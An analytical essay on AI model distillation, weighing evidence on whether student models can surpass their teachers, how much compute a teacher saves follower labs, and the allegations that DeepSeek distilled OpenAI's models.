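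DeepSeek's 1.5B student scored 83.9% on MATH after learning from R1's long traces, which seems to conflict with this finding. But DeepSeek used over 100 times as many examples and started from a model that specialised in mathematics. Li and colleagues found that long traces did much less harm to a specialised 1.5B model than to a general one. They suggest that small models learn poorly from long traces partly because they lack knowledge of the subject.

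The labs accused of distilling Claude train models far larger than 3B, so this limit hardly affects them. But it means a strong teacher isn't much use to a lab that doesn't yet have a capable pretrained model.

### How few examples are enough

A large, well-pretrained student can learn a lot from little text. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) cites s1-32B, which trained on reasoning traces for just 1,000 questions and beat OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 27% on competition mathematics. The review also describes a team that used 3.2 million solutions.

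*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) compares a 32B Qwen model fine-tuned on 920 of R1's answers with three models trained from the same base by reinforcement learning alone. The distilled model scored 61.2% on AIME 2024 and 50.0% on AIME 2025. None of the others scored above 50.6% on the 2024 test or 33.3% on the 2025 test, although they were each trained on 8,000 to 57,000 problems.

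The 920 problems came from past AIME competitions, so they were excellent preparation for the test. But the distilled model also improved in science, scoring 60.0% on GPQA compared with 34.9% for the base model, and practice at competition mathematics can't easily explain that.

*Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which appears to be a later version of the same study, compared how the models wrote. The distilled model used logical connectors and human-sounding expressions much more often than the others. It was also more likely to try several approaches and to comment on its own progress. Since 920 answers can't contain much science or mathematics, the distilled model presumably learned most of what it needed in pretraining, then learned from R1's answers how to use that knowledge better.

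More examples still help a great deal on the hardest problems. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares Qwen models fine-tuned on s1's 1,000 examples with DeepSeek's students, which were trained on 800,000. At 32B, the two models scored about the same on GPQA (60.1% and 59.6%), and the one trained on fewer examples was slightly behind on MATH (87.0% and 91.4%). On AIME, it scored 36.7%, while DeepSeek's student scored 83.3%. These scores are noisy because each AIME problem is worth over three points, and DeepSeek's own figure for its student is 72.6%, but the gap is too large to be chance. At 14B, the model trained on fewer examples was well behind on all three benchmarks.

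### What the imitators of ChatGPT copied

Distillation looked much less promising in 2023. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned models of 1.5B to 13B parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. The results impressed the researchers at first. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

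On tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving, however, the students were no better than the models they had started from, and training on more ChatGPT text didn't help. In one example, a student answered a technical question with the same structure as ChatGPT (an overview, a list of differences and a summary) but got the content completely wrong. When ChatGPT used a list in its answer, the student also used one 81% of the time, compared with 13% for the original LLaMA model and 83% for ChatGPT when asked again.

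Copying a specific skill worked better than copying ChatGPT broadly. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13B model scored 20 before fine-tuning, 15 after training on general conversations, and 27 after training on 6,000 short questions and answers that resembled the test. ChatGPT scored 31. Some of the difference between the two fine-tuned versions may come from format, because the test requires brief answers and training on conversations taught the model to write long ones. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that matching ChatGPT broadly would take an enormous dataset, and that developers of open models would do better to improve their pretrained models.

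The AIME scores of R1's students show that distillation can copy more than style, because AIME grades only the final answer. These students had several advantages over those of 2023. They were trained on R1's reasoning as well as its final answers, and DeepSeek used about 27 times as many tokens as Gudibande and colleagues' largest dataset contained. The best of them also started from much stronger pretrained models, as Gudibande and colleagues had recommended.

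Style is also harder to separate from ability in reasoning models. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on long traces mostly changed how readily students used words such as "wait" and "but". A model often writes these words when it is about to check a step or try something else, so they may reflect ability as well as style.

### From one benchmark to general ability

All these experiments measure a few abilities, mainly in mathematics, but a follower lab usually wants a model that is good at nearly everything. Anson Ho's estimate for Epoch AI is that a teacher reduces the compute needed for such a model several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

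Ho expects less from followers' own research and from reproducing leaders' methods. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for purchasing power, so followers are unlikely to have better researchers. Reproducing methods can be quick. An academic team came fairly close to the protein-structure model AlphaFold 2 within seven months, scoring 80.3% on one measure compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2%. The team had only limited public information about how AlphaFold 2 worked. But leaders can copy followers' methods too, so copying doesn't help followers much more than it helps leaders.

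Ho first looks at models distilled from R1. On GPQA, distillation let them match ordinary models that had used several times as much pretraining compute. On MATH, they matched models that had used hundreds of times as much or more. Ho finds such a large difference between two benchmarks suspicious.

The way scores are converted into compute can explain some of it. Suppose ten times as much pretraining compute adds s points to a model's score, and distillation adds p points. Distillation then appears to cut the compute needed by a factor of 10^(p/s). If p is 10 and s is 20, that factor is about 3. If p is still 10 but s is 5, it is 100. A modest improvement can therefore look like a large compute saving on a benchmark where extra pretraining helps very little.

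If a follower wants a broadly capable model, its saving is limited by the subject where the teacher helps least. Suppose a teacher reduces the pretraining a student needs by a factor of 100 for mathematics, 5 for science and 1 (no saving) for factual recall. One pretraining run has to serve all three, so matching the teacher in all of them takes as much pretraining as factual recall requires.

Part of the R1 students' improvement also comes from learning to reason at all, which a model can do without a teacher. The 32B Qwen model scored 34.9% on GPQA before any reasoning training, 55.0% after DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning, and 62.1% when it was distilled instead. The first score comes from a different evaluation, but by these figures only 7 of the 27 points gained came from having a teacher. If the ordinary models in Ho's comparison hadn't learned to reason, he credits distillation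 with all 27.

Ho also writes that R1's students learned from the teacher's full probabilities, but DeepSeek says it fine-tuned them on text sampled from R1. The use of text makes the experiment more relevant to followers, because text is usually all they can get.

Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. For models of equal size, this means about a sixth of the compute. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so Ho treats sixfold as the most it could have saved. But that limit assumes that the competing models had no teachers. If they did, as the smaller Qwen3 models did, the comparison leaves out whatever compute distillation saved for both Olmo 3 and its competitors.

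Ho's last example is OpenAI's mini models, which run so fast that they probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Given Gudibande and colleagues' experience with crowd workers, this is weak evidence of equal ability, and Ho notes that the mini models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of knowledge. Smaller models also don't necessarily take less compute to train, since a model a fifth of the size takes as much compute if it trains on five times as many tokens. And OpenAI can give its own student models information that it doesn't sell to competitors.

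"Several-fold" is therefore a reasonable guess, not a measurement. The experiments do support Ho's view that the saving depends heavily on which abilities a lab wants. The saving can be very large for a lab that needs only competition mathematics, and much smaller for one that wants to match a leader in everything. Ho would also be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities.

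A several-fold saving would still make a big difference to a follower. If a lab has a tenth of a leader's compute and a teacher makes that compute go four times as far, the lab is effectively 2.5 times behind. If effective compute at the frontier grows tenfold a year, the lab's lag shrinks from twelve months to about five. Ho points out that leaders could reduce this benefit by withholding their most powerful models or selling them only to selected customers.

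## Experiments on whether a student can surpass its teacher

The argument that a student can never surpass its teacher starts from the loss function. A student trained on a teacher's text minimizes its average loss by matching the teacher's probabilities, including those of the teacher's mistakes. Suppose a teacher names Canberra as the capital of Australia 80% of the time and Sydney 20%. A student that matches these probabilities has an average loss of 0.50, while one that names Canberra 99% of the time has a loss of 0.93. Further training on the teacher's text would therefore make the second student less accurate.

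This is correct if the student fits its training text perfectly and the text is exactly what the teacher wrote. In practice, students often fail to learn errors that follow no pattern. Labs can also remove errors before training, or follow imitation with training that rewards correct answers instead of agreement with the teacher.

### When the student doesn't learn the errors

In *Born Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier, then trained an identical network from scratch on the first one's probabilities alone. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories, one teacher misclassified 18.25% of the test pictures and its student misclassified 16.95%. With another network, they used each student to teach the next, and the error rate fell from 17.2% to 15.5% after three generations.

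The student improved because the teacher's probabilities carry information that the labels lack. To find out which information mattered, Furlanello and colleagues shuffled the probabilities of the wrong answers. This preserved the teacher's confidence but removed the information about which wrong answers were more plausible. The first student's error rate rose to 17.84%, which was still lower than the teacher's, so about a third of the gain didn't depend on the removed information. These improvements are small, and a follower that sees only a teacher's text can't use this exact method.

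Larger improvements are possible when the student starts out more capable than the teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. They measured the result as

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher)/(ceiling − teacher)

where the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60, the student 75 and the ceiling is 90, the student has recovered half of the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% when the training also encouraged it to trust its own answers over the teacher's. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, students typically recovered only about 10%.

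GPT-4 presumably learned most of what it needed in pretraining, and the weak labels mainly indicated which task to do. A follower with a strong pretrained model could benefit in the same way from an old or cheap teacher. But this does not help a follower whose pretrained model is weaker than the teacher, which is the usual situation when a lab distils a frontier model.

### Outvoting and removing errors

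A lab can also combine teachers. If three teachers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 78% of the time, so a student that copies the majority can beat each of them. Voting doesn't help if the teachers all make the same errors.

Hinton and colleagues tested this on speech recognition in their 2015 paper. They trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting values. A single network classified 58.9% of short stretches of sound correctly, and the ten combined classified 61.1% correctly. A student of the same size as one network, trained on the ten networks' combined probabilities, reached 60.8%, almost two points above a typical teacher but slightly below the group.

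Teachers can also have different strengths. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes training one specialist model for science and mathematics, one for programming and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. Microsoft then fine-tuned a single model on the reasoning traces of all three. A student trained this way can be better overall than any of its teachers, even if it is slightly worse than each teacher in that teacher's specialty.

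Filtering brings in information from outside the teacher. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, write out its reasoning on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. They kept the reasoning that led to the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on it and repeated the process. The model's score rose from 36.6% to 68.8%. Fine-tuning on the right answers without the reasoning gave 60.0%, so training on the task accounted for much of the gain, and the model's own successful reasoning accounted for the remaining nine points.

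Filtering seems to matter less for today's long reasoning traces. Guha and colleagues found no significant improvement from filtering answers, and Microsoft AI found that traces with wrong final answers were about as useful for training as correct ones. A long trace can contain many good steps and one mistake that makes the final answer wrong. Filtering also can't supply a solution to a problem that the teacher never solves.

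### Reinforcement learning with and without imitation

Reinforcement learning uses the same outside check, but the model keeps generating new attempts as it improves. The clearest case of a student passing its teacher this way is Skywork-OR1, which started from a 32B model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. An early version roughly matched R1 on AIME 2024. The final version, described in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), beat R1 by 82.2% to 79.8% on that test and by 73.3% to 70.0% on AIME 2025. It still trailed R1 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, by 63.0% to 65.9%.

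So a student with a twentieth of its teacher's parameters outperformed the teacher in competition mathematics, but it hadn't passed the frontier, because OpenAI's o3 had already scored 91.6% on AIME 2024.

Reinforcement learning can also work without imitation of reasoning. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from the same pretrained model as R1 but gave it no example solutions. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right and the response had the required format. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, or 77.9% in a revised version of the paper. Its answers grew longer during training, and it increasingly rechecked its own steps.

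But R1-Zero was less useful than R1. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. In the revised paper, it scored 46.6 on an instruction-following test, compared with 83.3 for R1, and 50.0% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 65.9%. It scored higher than R1 on GPQA's science questions, 75.8% to 71.5%.

An intermediate version of R1, fine-tuned on a few thousand cold-start examples, scored 71.7 on following instructions but only 59.0% on AIME, well below R1-Zero. Further reinforcement learning and fine-tuning raised both scores. In this case, imitating the examples mostly helped the model write clearly and follow instructions, while reinforcement learning produced its mathematical ability. However, R1-Zero started from a very large pretrained model, and the 32B Qwen model that DeepSeek trained without a teacher reached only 47.0% on AIME.

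### New abilities or better use of old ones

Even if reinforcement learning lifts a student's score above its teacher's, it may only be making the student more reliable at things it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that this is what current methods do. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, then

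pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a pretrained model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 90% on the first and lowers it to zero on the second. The average score on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, though, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained one can solve only the first.

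Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, in models of up to 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems when k was small, but the original models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the original 32B model solved about 9% more than the trained one at 128 attempts. When Yue and colleagues trained a model themselves, its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 fell.

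With so many attempts, a model might guess some answers correctly. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the original model's correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The model had answered 25 of these problems correctly at least once, and for 24 of them at least one solution used valid reasoning. The pattern was the same for programming problems, which are nearly impossible to pass by guessing.

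Distillation gave a different result. A 7B Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 beat its original version at every k tested, so it seems to have learned to solve problems that the original could not. This comparison involves only one distilled model, and its teacher was far larger. But if the result holds generally, followers depend on leaders more than their benchmark scores suggest, because they would need a teacher or more pretraining to gain new abilities.

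A student could surpass its teacher even if reinforcement learning only made it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. If a student solves a problem once in a hundred attempts and reinforcement learning makes it succeed nearly every time, it can beat a teacher that succeeds half the time. This kind of improvement is valuable because most users want a correct answer on the first attempt.

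Several replies dispute the claim that nothing new becomes solvable. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems while training a 7B Qwen model. Some problems that the model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but as training went on, the model lost the ability to solve others, and these losses increasingly hid the gain. When the training used only problems that the model had failed in all eight initial attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. A fall in the total number of solvable problems therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned nothing new.

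*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains why a model can stop solving some problems after reinforcement learning. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts, but only an 8% chance in eight. Training typically uses small groups of attempts, so there is rarely a success to reinforce, while updates from other problems keep changing the model. In a test with 3,000 problems, ordinary reinforcement learning lost these rare solutions, but keeping the model close to its original behaviour on the problems at risk preserved them.

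Other evidence comes from artificial tasks, where researchers can control which skills a model has already learned. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes experiments in which reinforcement learning substantially raised pass@k on puzzles such as Countdown, where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites findings that fall between the two positions. They suggest that models may learn to combine skills from pretraining in new ways, but it is unclear whether models can learn completely new skills.

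The distinction may matter less than it seems, since a mathematician who proves a new theorem also mostly combines known techniques. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of reward methods, called the question unresolved in February, and later results still conflict. In November, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning changed which answers a model gave but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally. This supports Yue and colleagues, but only for arithmetic.

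Most of this research uses small models and short training runs. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would change the result. They suggested that models may need to interact with an environment over many steps to discover new strategies. Frontier labs now train their models this way.

### A reasoning model without a teacher

Microsoft tried to build a competitive reasoning model without distilling another company's. MAI-Thinking-1, released in June 2026, has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token. Microsoft AI trained it on about 34 trillion tokens before reinforcement learning, which works out at about twice the compute of R1's pretraining. The company says it used no text written by language models in the main pretraining phase and began reinforcement learning from a model with "no prior exposure to reasoning traces".

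The model did learn from its own traces. Microsoft periodically collected successful attempts from a reinforcement learning run, fine-tuned an earlier version of the model on them, and resumed reinforcement learning from there. About a million traces were enough for the fine-tuned model to match the one that produced them. This let Microsoft recover from failed runs and transfer progress to newer pretrained models.

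Teaching a model with its own output doesn't always work well. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) tested a method in which a model acts as its own teacher after seeing extra information, such as the solution to a problem. The method made reasoning models worse on long traces. Microsoft's method instead trained the model on solutions it had found without such help.

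The table compares the result with other models' scores, all in percentages. SWE-Bench Pro tests software engineering, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests work on the command line. Microsoft took the other models' scores from their developers, so test conditions may differ.

| Model | GPQA | SWE-Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 84.2 | 52.8 | 46.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3 | 53.4 | 65.4 |
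| GPT 5.4 | 92.8 | 57.7 | 75.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 90.5 | 58.6 | 66.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 86.2 | 58.4 | 69.0 |

MAI-Thinking-1 also scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, where Opus 4.6 scored 99.8%. In blind comparisons, people preferred it to the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 49% to 45%, but preferred Opus 4.6 to it by 52% to 43%. Microsoft says the model doesn't lead the field. It is close to the leaders in mathematics and on one software benchmark, but far behind on command-line tasks, which it wasn't specifically trained for.

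In *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI also argues that distillation has a ceiling, because an imitator is "fundamentally tied to the design choices of its teacher" and adapts poorly to new situations. The announcement doesn't compare the model with a version trained by distillation, so the argument explains Microsoft's approach but isn't an experimental finding. The table gives it little support, since Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 both scored higher than Microsoft's model on all three benchmarks. Anthropic accuses Moonshot, which developed Kimi K2.6, of distilling Claude, and GLM-5.1 has faced similar allegations.

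It is also doubtful that the training data was free of reasoning traces, because they are now widespread online. The web pages Microsoft collected run up to September 2025 and the PDFs up to December 2025, long after DeepSeek released R1 with its traces visible to everyone. Microsoft scored web pages with a detector of AI-written text, removed websites that had a lot of it, and excluded Hugging Face, where developers share datasets and models. These steps would catch many traces, but detectors make mistakes, and Microsoft describes the filtering as "an effort".

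A small leak could matter, since other experiments have taught a strong pretrained model to reason with about a thousand examples. But those experiments trained the model directly on the examples, and stray traces among 34 trillion tokens would have a much weaker effect. Microsoft's early checkpoints also reasoned badly. On one AIME problem, an early version guessed at possible values, while a later one derived each candidate and checked it. This suggests that much of the ability developed during reinforcement learning, regardless of what the model had read before.

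Microsoft has overstated the purity of its data before. It said that its MAI models used only commercially licensed data, but The Decoder's *Microsoft trained its MAI models on unlicensed web data* pointed out that Microsoft's technical report lists Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web. Other companies' models also helped prepare the data. For example, a Qwen model judged the quality of web pages about programming, although it didn't write any of the text.

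MAI-Thinking-1 is therefore good evidence that a well-funded lab can get near the frontier without deliberately distilling a competitor, but weaker evidence that it can do so without any help from other models. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Develops Rocket AI Framework To Train Advanced Models Independently* reports Microsoft's claim that its three-trillion-parameter MAI Base 2 has since passed Claude Opus 4.8 on a combined reasoning benchmark. Few followers have Microsoft's resources, however.

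### Passing a teacher and passing the frontier

Two cases from practice seem to show students beating their teachers outright. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet, was once ahead of the larger Opus, probably with Sonnet 3.5. He attributes much of that lead to distillation from Opus checkpoints, and he treats it as a precedent for thinking that a follower could overtake a leader.

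Sonnet 3.5 beat the Opus model then on sale, but it may not have been a student. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training it. Even if Lambert is right about the distillation, Anthropic owned both models and could train Sonnet with better data, newer methods and unreleased versions of Opus, advantages that an outside lab would not have.

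The second case involves an outside lab. In April 2026, the White House said in a memorandum that models built through unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied with results from ten hacking scenarios in which a model had to find and exploit a security flaw on its own. One was based on an account takeover at a large American bank. GLM 5.1 did better than Claude Opus 4.6, which GLM's developer had allegedly distilled. Qwen 3.6 Plus, whose developer faces the same allegation, also regularly beat Opus 4.6.

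Since the flaws weren't public, the models can't have memorised the solutions, which makes this better evidence than most benchmarks. But ten scenarios are a small sample from one field, and the scores may partly reflect each model's willingness to attempt an attack as well as its skill. The distillation is also only alleged, so GLM 5.1 might have learned its hacking skills elsewhere. If the allegation is true, the result contradicts the idea that a student can never surpass its teacher, and the most likely explanation is that the developer added training of its own.

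GLM 5.1 still didn't pass the frontier. Lebovic found that it did worse than Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, both available by the time he published. A student always starts late, because the teacher has to exist before anyone can collect its outputs. If a follower takes four months to train and release its student, and effective compute at the frontier grows tenfold a year, the leader's effective compute will have grown by a factor of about 2.2 in the meantime. The student has to beat its teacher by that much to catch up with the leader.

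The leader can also use every method that lets a student surpass its teacher. It can filter answers, combine specialists and run reinforcement learning, all with a stronger model and more compute. To pass the frontier, a follower would have to use these methods better than the leader does, or use them on tasks the leader has neglected.

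## The allegations that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models

DeepSeek has mostly been the teacher in the experiments described so far, but OpenAI and American officials say that it was also a student. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed o1, the first well-known reasoning model. DeepSeek said that R1 rivalled the best American models at a fraction of the cost. On 27 January, technology shares lost almost $1 trillion. The next day David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, told Fox News that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

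If Sacks was right, R1 is an example of a capability spreading from a leader to a follower. Otherwise, it shows that a follower with fewer chips can reproduce a leader's advance within months of learning that it is possible.

### A model that called itself ChatGPT

People had begun to suspect DeepSeek a month earlier, when it released V3, the model it built R1 on. EMEA Tribune's *Why DeepSeek's new AI model thinks it's ChatGPT*, a republished TechCrunch article, reported that V3 identified itself as ChatGPT, gave instructions for OpenAI's API when users asked about DeepSeek's, and told some of the same jokes as ChatGPT. Lucas Beyer, an AI researcher quoted by Neowin, asked V3 eight times what it was, and it answered "ChatGPT" five times. With so few attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%, but the mistake was clearly not rare.

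Distillation would explain why a model introduces itself as ChatGPT. If a lab fine-tunes a model on ChatGPT's answers, and ChatGPT introduces itself in some of them, the model learns to introduce itself the same way.

But ordinary pretraining could have the same effect. DeepSeek's pretraining data for V3 ran to July 2024, after people had been posting ChatGPT's answers online for more than a year and a half. Far fewer pages would have shown a chatbot calling itself DeepSeek, so "ChatGPT" could be the most likely answer even if nobody at DeepSeek had ever sent OpenAI a request. The web also contains many instructions for OpenAI's API and many jokes copied from ChatGPT.

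Other models have also misidentified themselves. Neowin mentions that Google's Gemini-Pro, when asked in Chinese, claimed to be Wenxin, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. Google had little to gain from distilling Wenxin, so Chinese web text is the more likely cause.

The weight of V3's answers as evidence depends on how much more often models give such answers with distillation than without it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers would call themselves ChatGPT, compared with 30% of models that had only seen such answers on the web. Someone who initially thought distillation was as likely as not should then raise its probability to two in three, which is a real change but far from proof.

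A lab can also train a model to identify itself correctly. DeepSeek's fine-tuning data for R1 included "self-cognition" examples, which presumably cover what the model should call itself. A lab that wanted to hide distillation could easily remove the teacher's name from its data, so a model that identifies itself correctly may still have been distilled.

Value the Markets' *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* notes that such answers needn't indicate theft, because chatbots often make things up. It also quotes Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, who thought the obvious reason DeepSeek hadn't disclosed its training data was that "they harvested ChatGPT for training data". But leading American labs keep their training data secret too, so DeepSeek's secrecy is weak evidence that it did this.

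### What OpenAI and Microsoft reported in January 2025

Account records are better evidence, because web text can't explain requests to OpenAI's API. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) reported that in autumn 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people they believed might be linked to DeepSeek taking a large amount of data through the API. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, alerted OpenAI. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said the activity could break OpenAI's terms of service, or mean the group was trying to get around limits on how much data it could collect.

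The timing fits the accusation. OpenAI previewed o1 in September, and DeepSeek released V3 in December and R1 in January. Since V3's pretraining data ended in July, any outputs DeepSeek collected in the autumn would most likely have been used for fine-tuning.

But Microsoft's researchers thought only that the people might be linked to DeepSeek. The researchers could see requests and answers, but not what anyone did with the answers afterwards.

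Labs also query competitors' models to evaluate their own. *DeepSeek-R1* compares R1 with GPT-4o and o1-mini, and in two of its evaluations GPT-4 Turbo judged which of two answers was better. Such testing sends automated requests to OpenAI's models. However, most benchmarks have only hundreds or thousands of questions, so testing is a poor explanation for very heavy use. Bloomberg didn't say how much data the group took.

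OpenAI was more cautious in public than Sacks. According to Report's *OpenAI says it has evidence China's DeepSeek used its model* (2025), it told the Financial Times that it had seen "some evidence" of distillation and suspected DeepSeek was responsible. It told Semafor that it was reviewing "indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models" (*OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model*, 2025). Sacks called the evidence "substantial" but didn't describe it, and according to Semafor he said only that intellectual property theft was "possible".

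OpenAI also declined to give details to Fortune's reporter. In *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*, Nolan (2025) judged that OpenAI would struggle to prove what DeepSeek had done unless it had access to DeepSeek's internal data.

Officials still became more confident. In April 2025, the House Select Committee on China concluded that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to create R1. A year later, Mahmood (2026), who works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, quoted this finding in his testimony to the same committee, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, and said that independent reporting had corroborated it. One of the two articles he cites is Nolan's, which relays the claims of Sacks and OpenAI without testing them. Mahmood also treats V3's references to itself as ChatGPT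 as a sign of how heavily DeepSeek had distilled.

### DeepSeek's account and the Nature review

DeepSeek gave a detailed account of its data in September 2025, when Nature published the R1 paper. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) says that DeepSeek pretrained V3 only on "plain web pages and e-books" and added no synthetic data. DeepSeek also said it did not intentionally include text from OpenAI's models in the cooldown, the last part of pretraining, when labs often use their best data. But it acknowledged that some web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly.

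This is distillation in a loose sense, because V3 trained on another model's outputs. But it requires no deception, and any lab that collects text from the web will pick up some of the same pages.

The paper also describes where the data for R1's later training came from.

| Training data | Source, according to DeepSeek |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero | The model's own attempts, scored by automatic checks |
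| Cold-start examples for R1 (thousands) | R1-Zero's correct solutions, which people and V3 rewrote |
| Reasoning examples for fine-tuning (about 600,000) | Correct answers from an intermediate version of R1 |
| Other examples for fine-tuning (about 200,000) | Partly the data that DeepSeek had used to fine-tune V3 |
| Preference data on helpfulness (66,000 pairs) | V3's judgements of which answer was better |

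None of these sources is an OpenAI model. The table also conflicts with Mahmood's testimony that DeepSeek researchers probably used a few accounts to create a few thousand samples. Mahmood cites the R1 paper for this claim, but the paper says that R1-Zero generated its thousands of cold-start examples.

DeepSeek's account is weakest on V3's fine-tuning. Its explicit denial concerns pretraining, but DeepSeek used the fine-tuned V3 in almost every later stage. V3 was used to rewrite R1's cold-start examples, judge some of the reasoning answers and generate the preference data, and some of V3's fine-tuning data was reused for R1. If DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on OpenAI's outputs, those outputs would have influenced R1 even if everything in the table is true.

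R1's reasoning is harder to attribute to OpenAI. The web pages in V3's pretraining data can't have included o1's answers, because the data was collected before o1 existed. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning from anyone who bought its answers. Nolan suggests that the step-by-step answers could still have helped train a rival. That is possible, but R1-Zero learned to write long reasoning through reinforcement learning, without example solutions. R1's conversational tone also has a documented origin, because DeepSeek had people rewrite R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style.

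According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, R1 is thought to be the first major language model to be peer reviewed. In response to the reviewers, DeepSeek added details about the kinds of data it had used and described the model in less human terms. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the reviewers, called the process "a very welcome precedent". In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, another reviewer, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, said that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", so that other researchers could check and improve its methods.

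Reviewers can judge whether a method is plausible, but they normally have to rely on a company's own account of its training data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek's claim that V3's pretraining used only web pages and e-books, but also its statement that it gets proprietary datasets from outside providers under signed agreements. Both can be true if the licensed data went into fine-tuning or into other models.

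Open-Reasoner-Zero and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 have since made the method more credible, so DeepSeek probably didn't need o1's outputs to build a model like R1. It might still have used them to save time.

### OpenAI's memo of February 2026

OpenAI made more specific accusations on 12 February 2026 in *Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI*, a memo to the House Select Committee. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times, OpenAI's internal review suggested that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models automatically, and it described networks of unauthorised resellers. OpenAI had been banning users who broke its terms, but it said that distillation had continued and become more sophisticated.

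These claims are about access, which OpenAI is in a good position to observe. The News, which carried Reuters' report, quotes the memo as saying, "We have observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees". OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs and of using the outputs to train the next version of R1. The claim about training is an inference, because OpenAI can't see what happens on DeepSeek's computers, where the training would have taken place.

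This inference is reasonable because a competitor that writes software to collect large numbers of answers probably wants them for training. The hidden origin of the requests is weaker evidence. DeepSeek's paper says that o1's API was hard to access from mainland China, so an employee there who only wanted to test a model or get help with programming might also have used an intermediary. The volume of requests would help show which explanation is right, but Bloomberg's report doesn't include it. Anthropic did publish figures when it made its own accusation against DeepSeek later that month.

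Mahmood adds that, according to the memo, some labs were using OpenAI's models to filter training data and to stand in for human feedback. A student trained this way might pick up very little of the teacher's wording, so it might not call itself ChatGPT even if the teacher had contributed a lot to its training.

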